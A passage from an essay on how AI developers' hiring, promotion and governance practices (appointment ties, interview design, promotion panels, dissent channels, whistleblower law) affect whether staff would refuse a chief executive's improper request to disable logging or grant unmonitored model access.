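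Most of the people who spoke out were researchers or led safety work, and some had a public following, so they were not typical employees. The companies need such people, which is partly why they let them post freely on X. Recruiters, accountants and the engineers who maintain logs have less bargaining power, and hardly any of them appear in the year's news. A chief executive who wanted something improper would presumably ask someone who had never signed anything, rather than Hubinger or Marks.

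## How the power to appoint and promote builds personal loyalty

A chief executive can decide who gets the job, so he doesn't have to find such a person among his existing staff. Suppose Ruth's predecessor left and the chief executive promoted her over two more senior engineers. All three had passed the same culture interview and believed in the mission about equally. But only Ruth owes him her job, and she knows this when he asks her to switch off the log.

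If debts like hers explain much of the personal loyalty at a company, the values test at hiring matters less than its supporters and critics suppose. The company could select carefully for the mission and still end up with senior staff who follow the leader, because their loyalty formed after the interview. An appointment-based tie links a chief executive to a subordinate hired or promoted during his tenure. Finance researchers have measured how common these ties were at large companies and compared the results with what those companies did.

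### Appointees and fraud

In *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015) studied 2,736 companies between 1996 and 2006, or 17,797 company-years. They found 309 cases in which regulators or private plaintiffs had accused the chief executive of fraud. For each year, they calculated what share of the four top executives below the chief executive, and what share of the directors, had got their posts during his tenure. They controlled for the length of his tenure because both shares rise with it.

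Companies with more of the chief executive's appointees in either group were more likely to commit fraud, and their frauds were less likely to come to light. The opposite result was also plausible, because a chief executive who knows his team well might notice wrongdoing early, and colleagues who like him might warn him before he breaks a law he doesn't know about.

The second finding complicates the first, because researchers can count only the frauds that someone discovered. Suppose 4 of 100 companies with few appointees and 6 of 100 companies with many appointees commit fraud, and regulators catch 2 in each group. A count of detected frauds would show no difference. Khanna and colleagues therefore used a model that estimates the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection separately. Its estimates depend on assumptions about what affects each chance, so they are less secure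 than a count would be if all frauds were visible.

A chief executive who was already planning a fraud might appoint friends to help him, in which case the appointments would not have caused it. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds* (Khanna, Kim and Lu, 2014), an earlier summary of the work, reports that the link between appointees and fraud held up when the analysis used the deaths of executives and directors to isolate changes in the share of appointees, since those vacancies had nothing to do with anyone's plans. Frauds at companies with more appointees also took longer to detect, and the chief executive was less likely to lose his job afterward. Of the usual checks on a chief executive, only an independent audit committee, the group of directors that oversees the accounts, helped to offset the effect.

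Chief executives who had other ties to their executives or directors, through schools, past employers or social organizations, were not significantly more likely to commit fraud. Khanna and colleagues suggested that these ties involve weaker loyalty, and that people with similar careers may even compete with one another.

The contrast helps explain why an appointee might go along with the boss. She may feel indebted to him, or he may have picked her because she already agreed with him. The study can't fully separate these explanations. But people who share a background with the chief executive presumably share some of his opinions too, and that similarity had no significant effect, which slightly favors the first explanation. It also suggests that outsiders who worry about how many people at an AI developer once shared a house or an employer may be overlooking a more important tie, which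 is who appointed whom.

Financial fraud differs from using AI to gain power in that executives with shares can profit from inflated accounts, so some may have helped for the money. But both schemes need a few people to cooperate and several others to keep quiet.

### Executives who arrived before the boss

Appointees may also do less to restrain a chief executive who is merely making a bad decision. *Bottom-up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues, 2013) counted an executive as independent if she had joined the company before the current chief executive took over. Companies with fewer independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. These results held after controlling for board independence.

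A fuller version of the study, in Sauvagnat's doctoral thesis (2012), used data on the best-paid executives of about 1,850 large American companies a year from 1992 to 2009. It used two measures of the share hired after the chief executive. A one-standard-deviation rise in that share went with a return on assets 0.8 percentage points lower by one measure and 0.5 points lower by the other, a noticeable but modest difference given the average return of 8.6 percent. The gap was larger after acquisitions worth more than $300 million. According to strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives*, buyers with fewer independent executives had lost about 45 percent after four years, compared with 16 percent for those with more.

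Both measures are crude. The first relies on executives' joining dates, which companies often don't report, and for nearly half of the company-years it rests on a single executive. The second counts people as new when they first appear in a database of top earners, so it wrongly includes some long-serving employees whom the chief executive had just promoted. When Sauvagnat compared each company only with itself at other times, the first measure was no longer statistically significant, but the second still was. This difference may be chance, but you would also expect it if promotion, like hiring, creates loyalty, because the second measure partly captures promotion.

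The thesis also acknowledges another explanation, that powerful chief executives both make bad acquisitions and replace executives with friends, without one causing the other. Landier and colleagues preferred to think that independent executives discipline the boss, as the doubting engineer does in their model of dissent. An earlier draft, *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2006), described how executives might do this without open conflict. Because their work is complex and hard to monitor, they can put in less effort, change the plan slightly, or lie about whether it is feasible. According to the draft, the drawback is that a company full of skeptics may never do anything wholeheartedly.

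Working slowly wouldn't help Ruth, but she could lie to the chief executive and say the software can't exempt a single account. An engineer who had worked under his predecessor might find that lie easier to tell.

### Directors the chief executive helped to choose

A board is supposed to stop a chief executive when his subordinates won't, but he often has a say in who joins it. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) called directors co-opted if they had joined after the chief executive took office. In their sample of large American companies from 1996 to 2010, 47 percent of directors were co-opted. Boards are usually more likely to dismiss a chief executive when the company performs badly, but the link between performance and dismissal was about two-thirds weaker when the co-opted share was one standard deviation higher. Chief executives with more co-opted directors were also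 paid more, without more of their pay depending on performance.

Many of the co-opted directors, those who joined the board after the chief executive took office, counted as independent under the usual rules because they had no job or business with the company, but they monitored much like the other co-opted directors. Only independent directors who had joined before the chief executive were associated with closer monitoring, and they held about a third of the seats.

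OpenAI's history partly supports this. Ilya Sutskever thought it impossible to remove Sam Altman until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him, which suggests that Sutskever saw the directors' personal ties as the main obstacle. But Helen Toner would count as co-opted, since she joined the board in 2021, two years after Altman became chief executive. She still voted to dismiss him, so when a director joined is only a rough sign of whom she feels she owes. OpenAI's board also belonged to a nonprofit, unlike the boards in the study.

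The measures are even less useful for companies whose founders still run them. Dario Amodei has been Anthropic's chief executive from the start, so every executive there counts as his appointee, just as every executive at xAI counts as Elon Musk's. But the two companies may not be equally dependent on their leaders, because it matters more who decided on each appointment and who could reverse it. A trust generally elects most of Anthropic's board, so fewer directors probably feel they owe Amodei their seats. Many managers also owe their posts to someone else, chiefly his sister, who seems unlikely to lead opposition to him.

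### How honest bosses get yes-men

Leaders can get something that looks like loyalty without asking for it. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed that ordinary performance reviews can produce it even when the boss is honest and doesn't enjoy flattery. In many jobs, a manager can't count what an employee produces or see how carefully she worked, so he judges her work partly by whether her conclusions match what he already believes.

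An example with invented numbers shows why this is reasonable and where it goes wrong. An engineer has to find out whether a new model is safe to release, and "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely. Her finding is right 80 percent of the time if she tests the model carefully and 50 percent of the time if she guesses. Her manager's own impression is right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. He gives her a bonus if her finding matches his impression.

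If she tests the model carefully, her finding matches his impression 62 percent of the time, because both are right in 56 percent of cases and both are wrong in 6 percent. A guess matches only 50 percent of the time, so the bonus gives her a reason to test carefully, provided she doesn't know what he thinks.

If she learns his opinion over lunch, she can repeat it and earn the bonus every time without running any tests. He then learns nothing from her report, and if he acts on it he will be right 70 percent of the time instead of 80. He also loses the reports he most needs, which are those where careful tests contradict his impression. In those cases, the tests are right 63 percent of the time.

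Employees usually know their boss's opinion only roughly, and in Prendergast's model they shade their reports toward what they think it is. The boss could end this by paying employees the same whatever they report, but then they would have no financial reason to work hard. An employer who relies on subjective judgment therefore has to accept less honest reports to get more effort.

Hiring for mission should make this trade-off easier. Someone who cares whether the model is safe will test it without a bonus, so her employer can avoid rewarding agreement. But a company could lose that advantage by appraising employees on their belief in the mission, as OpenAI did when it tied pay levels partly to the charter. A manager can't independently measure belief, so he will probably compare an employee's reading of the charter with his own. An employee who wants a promotion then has reason to learn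 her manager's reading, and he has the same reason to learn his own boss's. The chief executive's reading could reach everyone this way without his ordering anyone to adopt it.

Critics of mission-aligned hiring say that staff share the same opinions because of who joins and who leaves. In Prendergast's account, staff can sound just as uniform while many privately disagree. A colleague who refused an order would find these private dissenters easier to win over than sincere believers, but she would have no way to know they were there.

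A leader who often tells staff what he thinks may make the problem worse. Anyone who wants to please Amodei, for instance, can learn what to say from his companywide talks. How much harm this does depends on whether managers promote people who contradict him, which promotion rules can address.

### Three helpers out of twenty

Over years of reviews, meetings and small favors, a leader also learns who questions an odd request and who just carries it out. This knowledge can matter more than the average quality of the staff.

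Suppose twenty people have the access needed to help with some misuse, the misuse takes three of them, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of complying. If the leader picks three at random, the chance that all three comply is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If he can tell who would comply, he succeeds as long as at least three of the twenty would, and the chance of that is about 79 percent.

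Now suppose the company hires better people, each of whom would comply with a probability of only 0.1. The leader who picks at random succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, an eighth as often as before, while the leader who can choose still succeeds about 32 percent of the time. To reduce his chance of success to the 0.8 percent that the random leader started with, the company would have to cut the probability that each person complies to about 0.02, or one in fifty, and interviews are unlikely to screen people that well.

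Better average hiring still helps, since a fall from 79 to 32 percent is large. But most of the protection it appears to give depends on the leader not knowing his staff or not being free to choose among them. Growth can also cancel the improvement. If the company grows and gives forty people the access instead of twenty, a leader who can choose succeeds about 78 percent of the time, even if each person has only a 10 percent chance of complying. Cutting the number from twenty to ten helps about as much as halving each person's chance of complying, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice what he is doing.

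Real leaders misjudge people. If only 60 percent of those he thinks are compliant really are, three of them will all agree about 22 percent of the time. That is far below 79 percent but still 27 times the figure for a random choice, and a single refusal could expose him. The calculation also assumes that people decide independently, but colleagues influence one another. In the extreme case, either all twenty would comply or none would. If the chance that they all would is 20 percent, a leader who can choose succeeds 20 percent of the time, the same as one who can't.

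A leader can also change who the twenty are. Each time he gives one of their jobs to someone he knows to be compliant, he relies less on luck. Rulers who coup-proof their armies choose officers this way, and a chief executive could do the same through ordinary promotions that nobody would think to question.

### Musk's ultimatum at Twitter, and xAI

In November 2022, three weeks after buying Twitter, Elon Musk made its employees choose between accepting his terms and leaving. He had already laid off about half of the roughly 7,500 staff. On November 16, he emailed the rest that they would need to be "extremely hardcore" and work long hours at high intensity. Anyone who wanted to stay had to click a link by 5 p.m. Eastern time the next day, and anyone who didn't would get three months' severance. Hundreds of employees let the deadline pass, and some press estimates put the number above a thousand.

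Musk asked for hard work, not personal loyalty, and a new owner could reasonably want to know who would accept his plans. But he had told employees little about those plans, so those who said yes mostly did so because they trusted him or needed the job. People with good offers elsewhere could leave most easily, while those whose visas depended on Twitter had a strong reason to stay, whatever they thought of him. The ultimatum therefore tended to keep people who believed in him and people with poor job prospects elsewhere, and the second group resembles the mediocre ministers in Zakharov's model.

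Staff also knew what could happen to critics. Earlier that week, Musk had fired Eric Frohnhoefer, an engineer who had contradicted him on Twitter about why its Android app was slow. The company also fired several people who had criticized Musk on its internal Slack.

Less is public about xAI, which Musk founded with eleven others in 2023. It has asked applicants for a statement of exceptional work, which tests ability rather than belief. In March 2026, Musk wrote that he and a colleague were reviewing the company's interview records to contact promising people it had rejected. Any who joined would know they owed their jobs to him and not to xAI's recruiters.

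By February 2026, half of xAI's twelve founders had left. One cited illness, and another left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, so the departures don't show that Musk pushed out people who disagreed with him. But the engineer Benjamin De Kraker wrote in February 2025 that xAI had told him to delete a post or lose his job, and he resigned. The post ranked xAI's unreleased model, Grok 3, below some of OpenAI's models. By his account, the company objected that he had acknowledged the model's existence, which Musk had already done in public.

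Departures, whatever their causes, give a leader vacancies to fill. If half of a senior team leaves within three years and he picks the replacements, half of the team will owe him their posts, even if he never considers loyalty. Fast growth, as at Anthropic, has the same effect, but xAI also lost people who had helped found the company and probably felt freer than a new recruit to tell Musk he was wrong.

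### The president's priorities on a job application

In May 2025, the White House and the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's human resources agency, issued a "Merit Hiring Plan" that added four short essay questions to applications for most civil service jobs. One asked applicants how they would "help advance the President's Executive Orders and policy priorities". According to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Unions Sue Over ‘Loyalty Question’ in Trump Hiring*, the question also asked them to name one or two orders or initiatives that were significant to them and explain how they would help carry them out.

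The plan also gave agency leaders a larger role in choosing staff. According to Lawfare, they or their designees would act as a hiring committee and hold a final "executive interview" to confirm a candidate's organizational fit and commitment to American ideals. Political appointees could therefore influence who got a career job, which creates ties between them and the people they help hire, whatever those people wrote in their essays.

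Lynch (2025) objected in a congressional letter to OPM that federal workers swear an oath to the Constitution, and that this oath does not require them to defend executive orders or be loyal to a president. Three federal unions sued in November 2025, arguing that the question compelled some applicants to speak about politics, discouraged others from speaking freely, and let agencies discriminate by viewpoint.

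The government had a serious defense. Scott Kupor, OPM's director, said that the essays were optional and that hiring decisions could not consider political or ideological beliefs. Law360's *American Federation of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Kupor et al* reported that the administration argued in court that there was no evidence the question hurt anyone's chances. Much of the plan carried out hiring reforms that both parties had wanted, according to Axios' *White House sued over its "loyalist" hiring policy* (2025). Civil servants also have to carry out an elected president's lawful policies, including ones they dislike, so an agency has a legitimate interest in whether a candidate could do that well.

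FedManager's *Federal Unions Escalate Challenge Over OPM Hiring Essays* reported that the unions told the court in April 2026 they had learned that applicants could not skip the essays, which had been described as optional. OnLabor's *the loyalty litmus test in federal hiring* argued that even an optional question can be unlawful. For example, employers may not invite applicants to disclose a disability voluntarily and then use the answer to decide whom to hire. But the article conceded that the question demanded political loyalty less explicitly than the criteria the Supreme Court had struck down in earlier cases.

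On September 11, 2026, Judge George O'Toole in Boston blocked OPM from requiring agencies to include the question while the case continues. He found that the unions were likely to succeed in arguing that the question violated the First Amendment, according to one of the three unions (AFSCME, 2026). By then the question had appeared in more than 70,000 job postings, according to *Court Blocks Trump-Vance Administration’s Unlawful Loyalty Question for Federal Job Applicants* (Santizo, 2026), a statement from one of the groups representing the unions. But O'Toole found that he could not stop agencies from considering answers they already had, according to *Judge halts ‘favorite EO’ question on federal job applications* (Wagner, 2026).

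The ruling does not settle whether the question filled agencies with loyalists. O'Toole wrote that the case "is about speech, not about employment actions" (Gruenberg, 2026, *Judge stays Trump regime’s ‘loyalty question’ for federal job applicants*). An applicant who wanted the job could praise an order she despised, much as a candidate at Anthropic can claim not to care about the stock. The question may have had more effect on people who saw it and didn't apply.

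The First Amendment restricts the government, not private employers, so an AI developer in most of the United States could legally ask much more pointed questions about its chief executive. The federal case suggests that a question selects for loyalty to a leader rather than a mission if the best answer would change when the leader does. A new president can revoke the old one's orders on his first day, and an applicant would then need a different essay. The best answer to Anthropic's question about its stock would stay the same under a new chief executive. A question about how far a candidate agrees with Amodei's essays would select for loyalty to the leader.

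## Hiring and promotion practices that keep staff willing to refuse

A company that drops every interview question about its chief executive may still not know which candidates would refuse his orders. Interviews predict ordinary job performance only moderately well, and the research on them does not measure refusal.

### What interviews can detect

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that earlier researchers had overstated how well most selection methods work. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same job-related questions, predicted job performance best, with an average correlation of 0.42 between candidates' scores and their performance. For unstructured interviews the correlation was 0.19, half the earlier estimate. At these correlations, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen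 candidates will perform better about 64 percent of the time after a structured interview and 56 percent after an unstructured one.

How well interviews predict job performance also varies a lot between employers. The estimates in Sackett, Zhang and colleagues' *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023) imply that about one in ten structured interviews has a validity below 0.18, and about one in ten unstructured interviews has no validity.

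Suppose a structured interview predicts willingness to refuse an improper order as well as it predicts job performance, which is a generous assumption. If half of all applicants would refuse and the company hires the top-scoring fifth, about 74 percent of its hires would refuse, compared with about 61 percent if it used an unstructured interview. Both interviews improve on random hiring, but even the structured one leaves about a quarter of hires willing to comply, and a leader who can choose his helpers needs only a few of them.

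Judgments of fit are worse at predicting job performance. Arthur, Bell and colleagues (2006), in *The Use of Person–Organization Fit in Employment Decision Making*, combined studies of how well employees' values, goals or personalities matched their organization's. Fit correlated at 0.15 with job performance, 0.24 with staying in the job, and 0.31 with attitudes such as satisfaction and commitment. The correlation with performance fell to 0.06 once they accounted for those attitudes, and in some settings there may be no link. All the performance data came from existing employees, so this is only indirect evidence about applicants.

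Shared values predicted staying better than other kinds of fit did, with a correlation of 0.38, though this figure is based on only 942 people. A company that hires for shared values can therefore expect its staff to be content and to stay. That helps if they object, but contented staff may have less reason to look closely at what their leaders are doing.

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had agencies ask applicants about the president's priorities, but its own guidance, *Job-Fit Measures*, describes research on using fit to reject applicants as still in its infancy. Employers more often let applicants judge the fit for themselves before any tests, so that those who dislike what they see can withdraw.

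Without a written definition, "fit" can come to mean similarity to the interviewer. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite law firms, investment banks and consultancies, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. More than half of the interviewees called fit the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication. About four-fifths used a version of the "airplane test", judging whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. Many judged fit by hobbies and manner, and one lawyer explained that you use yourself to measure it "because that's all you have to go on". One manager opposed a candidate who had done well on the business problem, arguing that he was too interested in 18th-century literature and avant-garde film.

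AI developers have more serious criteria than shared hobbies, but their interviewers can still favor candidates who share their opinions. An interviewer who has adopted the chief executive's reading of the mission, and who judges candidates by how closely they resemble her, will select for that reading even if nobody asked her to. A Bloomberg reporter who spoke to candidates and recruiters said Anthropic wants people who think differently and push back, but also has a very defined sense of its own culture. A candidate might push back in a way that the culture admires, which would show little about whether she could oppose the culture itself.

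### Candidates who pay for coaching

Candidates for jobs at Anthropic spend an average of $4,600 on private coaching, Bloomberg reported. Some coaches sell material on which questions to expect, and others sell mock interviews. According to Axios, the head of one coaching company told Bloomberg that the price makes sense if the coaching raises a candidate's salary by $200,000.

Coaching doesn't always make interviews less accurate. *Does interview coaching increase validity?* (2008) describes a study in which Maurer and colleagues coached 146 public safety workers on the content of an interview and on expressing themselves clearly. The interview predicted performance better for them than for uncoached people, probably because candidates who can explain themselves are easier to judge. Klehe (2008) describes earlier work with police and fire departments in which coached candidates scored higher,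 even though every candidate had received a list of what the interview assessed. But the uncoached candidates had turned the coaching down, so they may have been less motivated.

Those interviews tested how people would handle a job. When an interview tests values, a coach can teach the candidate which values to express, which makes the answers clearer but no more truthful. The likely remedy is for the company to publish its questions and offer everyone the same preparation. *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity*, a paper on a medical school admissions test, suggests that commercial coaching may be less effective than people thought and that coaching from the organization itself may be more effective. Publishing the questions would remove the advantage of paying for coaching, but it would also give candidates time to rehearse, so the company would need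 questions that are hard to answer falsely even with a month's notice.

### Two questions and a scoring rule

Melchers, Roulin and Buehl (2020), in *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews*, concluded that most applicants fake at least a little. Levashina and Campion, in *Measuring Faking in the Employment Interview* (2007), found that more than 90 percent of undergraduate job candidates faked, and that between 28 and 75 percent did something close to lying, depending on the type. Their example of a typical omission is a candidate who doesn't mention that she left a job partly because of a conflict with her supervisor. Interviewers who want to find people capable of opposing a superior therefore have to ask directly about such conflicts, because candidates tend to hide them.

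Levashina and Campion also found that candidates faked less on questions about past behavior than on questions about hypothetical situations, such as Anthropic's question about the stock. Follow-up questions increased faking, perhaps because they hint at what the interviewer wants to hear. Interviewers should therefore ask all the parts of a question at the start instead of improvising follow-ups.

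A company could ask these two questions:

- **Agreement:** "What have you done about the risks of AI before applying here, and what did it cost you?"
- **Independence:** "Tell me about a time when someone you respected, who had power over your career, asked you to do something you thought was improper. What did you know, how did you check it, whom did you tell, and what happened to you?"

Two interviewers would score each answer from 0 to 4 before discussing it. For agreement, a candidate gets one point each for acting before it could help her get this job, giving something up, explaining the mission in her own words, and naming something that would convince her the company was failing its mission. For independence, she gets one point each for objecting or refusing, knowing she could lose something by doing so, checking the facts or hearing the other side first, and responding in proportion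 to the harm.

To pass, a candidate needs at least 2 for agreement and 3 for independence. The company must not add the scores, because enthusiasm for the mission could then make up for never having contradicted anyone. A candidate with 4 for agreement and 1 for independence has the same total as one with 2 and 3, but only the second would pass.

Nobody has tested this rule. It rests on good evidence that structured questions and questions about past behavior work better than the alternatives, and on the assumption that someone who has opposed one superior is more likely to oppose another. A 23-year-old may never have had reason to oppose a boss, so an example involving a professor or a coach should count. The rule would also penalize candidates who were careful not to object because their visa or rent depended on their last job. Since a candidate can invent a story, the company should also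 ask to speak to someone who was there.

A leader could weaken the rule by influencing which stories earn credit. Interviewers at Anthropic might favor a candidate who stood up to Sam Altman, and interviewers at OpenAI might favor one who walked out on Elon Musk. The written standard should give a candidate no credit for opposing someone because that person is unpopular. It should also count cases where she opposed a leader she admired, which is Ruth's situation.

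### Interviewers and networks

The people who judge a candidate's independence should not work for the executive whose misuse they are supposed to guard against. A company could draw them from other divisions, pick them at random from a trained pool, and have a board committee audit a sample of their decisions. Rivera's findings suggest this matters, since interviewers who judge candidates against themselves will favor people like those in their own group. But her research did not compare interviewers from inside and outside a manager's reporting line. Outsiders know less about the job, so the hiring manager should still assess technical skill. A chief executive could get around the arrangement by keeping the final decision or by choosing the pool.

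Recruiting from several networks should reduce the chance that everyone learned the same reading of the mission from the same people. AI developers could hire from security agencies, hospitals, accountancy and academic fields outside AI, as well as from the AI safety community. In their study of fraud, Khanna and colleagues found no significant effect from executives' shared schools and past employers, which gives some reason to doubt how much varied recruiting would help.

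Diverse hiring also has a trade-off that its supporters may overlook. In the earlier example of twenty people with access, a leader who can choose whom to ask is far more likely to find three helpers if the twenty decide independently than if they all think alike. Diverse hiring may therefore make his search easier. But it also makes it almost certain that at least one of the twenty would object, compared with an 80 percent chance if they all think alike. Diverse hiring is therefore most useful when others can see what a leader has asked for, and least useful when he can ask in private.

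### Promotion by panel

A good interview loses much of its value if the chief executive later decides alone who gets the sensitive jobs. Having a panel choose makes it harder for him to fill those jobs with compliant people. Suppose three jobs each have four qualified candidates, only one of them compliant. He could pick the compliant candidate each time, but if a panel chooses without regard to his wishes, the chance that all three jobs go to compliant candidates is one in 64. The people a panel appoints also owe their jobs to several people rather than to him.

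The evidence for promotion panels is indirect, because the research on chief executives' appointees did not test them as a remedy. The argument for panels rests on whom the successful candidate feels she owes, since a panel does not necessarily judge people more accurately. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) combined 245 correlations from 86,311 people and found that validity depended partly on whether one interviewer or a board asked the questions, but boards did no better.

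Panels are slow, and a manager may resent working with a deputy he did not choose. As a compromise, a company could let him reject a candidate if he gives written reasons, but not choose who gets the job. It could also limit panels to the few dozen jobs that control access to its strongest models, its logs and its security systems, where the risk justifies the delay.

A chief executive can most easily undermine a selection panel by writing its shortlist. If all four candidates are compliant, the panel's choice makes no difference. He can also appoint panel members who want promotions themselves, or fill a vacancy with an acting appointment that lasts two years. The panel should therefore draw up its own shortlist and include people whose careers he does not control, and acting appointments should have a time limit.

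### Staff whom the chief executive cannot dismiss

Heads of security, safety and internal audit need more protection than fair promotion gives them, because their job may require them to stop the person who controls their pay. A board committee without executives could appoint them, set their pay and approve any dismissal. The best evidence for this is that independent audit committees helped to offset the effect that a chief executive's appointees had on fraud. The proposal for an inside supervisor applies the same idea to someone from outside the company, who would have the power to halt certain actions.

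A rule that covers only dismissal isn't enough. Rosie Campbell left OpenAI without being fired, after it dissolved her team. The committee should therefore also have to approve reorganizations, budget cuts and losses of access that affect these staff. A determined chief executive could still bypass them, for example by moving the log to a new system that another team maintains. These protections would also make an incompetent head of security harder to remove, which could be dangerous at a company that foreign governments want to steal from. The chief executive should be able to suspend such a person at once, provided the committee hears both sides within days.

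Staff can tell outside reviewers about problems they don't dare raise with their managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an independent party check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The paper notes earlier research in which employees told reviewers about breaches they had not reported to senior management, but warns that employees may also censor themselves. The more ambitious versions of the proposed review include staff interviews and take place every twelve months. The paper suggests that the board and bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could get a detailed report.

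Reviewers also bring security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their remedies include tracking which files reviewers open and splitting duties among reviewers. A leader could use those precautions as an excuse to give reviewers only hand-picked documents and have a company lawyer sit in on every interview. Reviewers should therefore choose whom they interview and speak to them alone.

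### What happens to people who object

Employees learn more from what happens to a colleague who objected than from written policy. A board committee could keep a confidential list of people who formally objected and compare their promotions, pay and departures over the next two years with those of similar colleagues.

The numbers would often be too small to prove anything. If 30 people objected, and 20 percent of comparable staff were promoted that year, you would expect six of the objectors to be promoted. If only three were, retaliation might have halved their chances, but three or fewer would also be promoted by chance about 12 percent of the time. With 100 objectors and ten promotions instead of twenty, chance would produce a result that low well under 1 percent of the time. Most companies would have to look into individual cases as well.

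Individual cases are hard to judge too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed after she opposed its plan for erotica in ChatGPT. It says that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this is "its own message" to the remaining staff. A committee that had seen her earlier appraisals and the complaint against her could have made a better-informed judgment and, without publishing the details, told staff whether it found the dismissal justified.

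This practice requires little beyond the committee's time, but there is hardly any direct evidence that it works. Oelrich's finding that fear of retaliation affects real decisions to report suggests the practice would help if staff trusted it. A leader could defeat the review by punishing people in ways it doesn't cover, such as giving them duller assignments and fewer invitations to meetings, or by discouraging them from objecting formally.

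### A duty to the charter

Companies can specify in employment contracts that staff owe a duty to the stated mission and not to any officer, much as federal employees swear an oath to the Constitution. Such a clause would probably do little on its own, because a chief executive can claim that a request serves the mission.

A specific rule would work better, such as: "Nobody may switch off a log or grant unmonitored access to a model without the written approval of a board committee. The company may not discipline an employee for refusing to do so without that approval." Ruth would then need no special insight or courage to refuse, because she could simply send her chief executive the approval form.

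The rule-minded respondents in Kelman and Hamilton's survey leaned toward obedience, so such people are poor safeguards without this kind of rule. When a rule requires refusal, though, they should be among the first to refuse. The rule would also help employees who, like Vendrov, can't win an argument with their leaders, because they could refuse without winning one.

The rule would cause some delay in emergencies, which the committee could reduce by keeping one member on call. A leader could weaken the rule by having it revised, by getting a loyal committee to approve exceptions in bulk, or by making sure its wording doesn't cover new systems. If the developer published the rule, people would at least notice a revision.

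### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department has run the best-known formal channel for disagreement since 1971, when many diplomats opposed the Vietnam War. Employees can send objections to a policy to senior officials without their superiors' consent. The department's policy planning staff handles the messages and must send a substantive reply, and the rules forbid retaliation.

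The channel's record is mixed at best. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues protested American silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The policy did not change, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes on the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. The next year, about a thousand signed a message against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they could get with the program or go. In July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and it fell a month later. By then the department had stepped up its preparations to evacuate Afghans, but it is hard to tell how much the warning contributed.

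Leaders can use such a channel to collect dissent and then ignore it. Messages can also leak to the press, as those on Syria and the travel ban did. But the channel puts warnings on record, so leaders cannot later claim that nobody told them, and it gives employees a respectable alternative to resigning. An AI developer that copied it should promise a written answer by a fixed date and send the board every message and its answer.

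The Dissent Channel is for disagreements about policy, while allegations of wrongdoing go to an inspector general. AI developers need the same separation. Someone who thinks the company is releasing models too fast wants to debate that with its leaders, whereas Ruth needs to reach somebody who can investigate her chief executive without telling him.

### Anonymous surveys

A company can use surveys to show employees how many of their colleagues would refuse to bypass a control. Twice a year, it could ask staff whether they would refuse a request to do so, what share of their colleagues they think would refuse, and whether anyone has made such a request. If 85 percent say they would refuse but guess that only 40 percent of their colleagues would, publishing both numbers should make employees feel less alone in refusing.

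People may overstate their courage in a survey, as they do in other hypothetical decisions. Surveys are also poor at detecting actual misuse. A leader who privately approaches three people at a company of 5,000 has reached 0.06 percent of the staff, and a few mistaken or mischievous answers from others would obscure their reports. An outside firm should run the survey and withhold results for small teams, because a leader could otherwise use them to find the teams most likely to comply. A leader could also stop publishing the results when they become awkward.

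### Whistleblower law and company policy

An employee who has tried the internal routes may still need legal protection, and until recently American law offered AI staff very little. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Sayidali and colleagues explained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but the risks these employees feared weren't illegal yet.

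California changed this in part with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. An expert group convened by the governor had recommended clear whistleblower protection in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), because whistleblowers can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. The law protects certain employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a catastrophic risk or a violation. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

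Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern through it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack. To use this channel, employees need only a good-faith belief that there is a danger or a violation. The law professor Lawrence Lessig would prefer that easier standard for all reports, according to Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law*. A court order to undo retaliation stays in force while the company appeals, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. That matters to a safety researcher, whose work may be out of date by the time an appeal ends.

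The law has large gaps. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The special protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The reported risk must threaten about 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

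Ruth might not qualify, because she maintains a log and a request for secret access doesn't obviously threaten anyone's life. But the law also requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, and California's general whistleblower statute still protects other employees who report violations. If the company had promised in its framework to log all use of its strongest model, switching off the log would probably be a violation that Ruth could report. A company can protect her by putting the log in its framework, or limit protection by keeping the framework vague and giving sensitive tasks to people whose job descriptions don't include safety.

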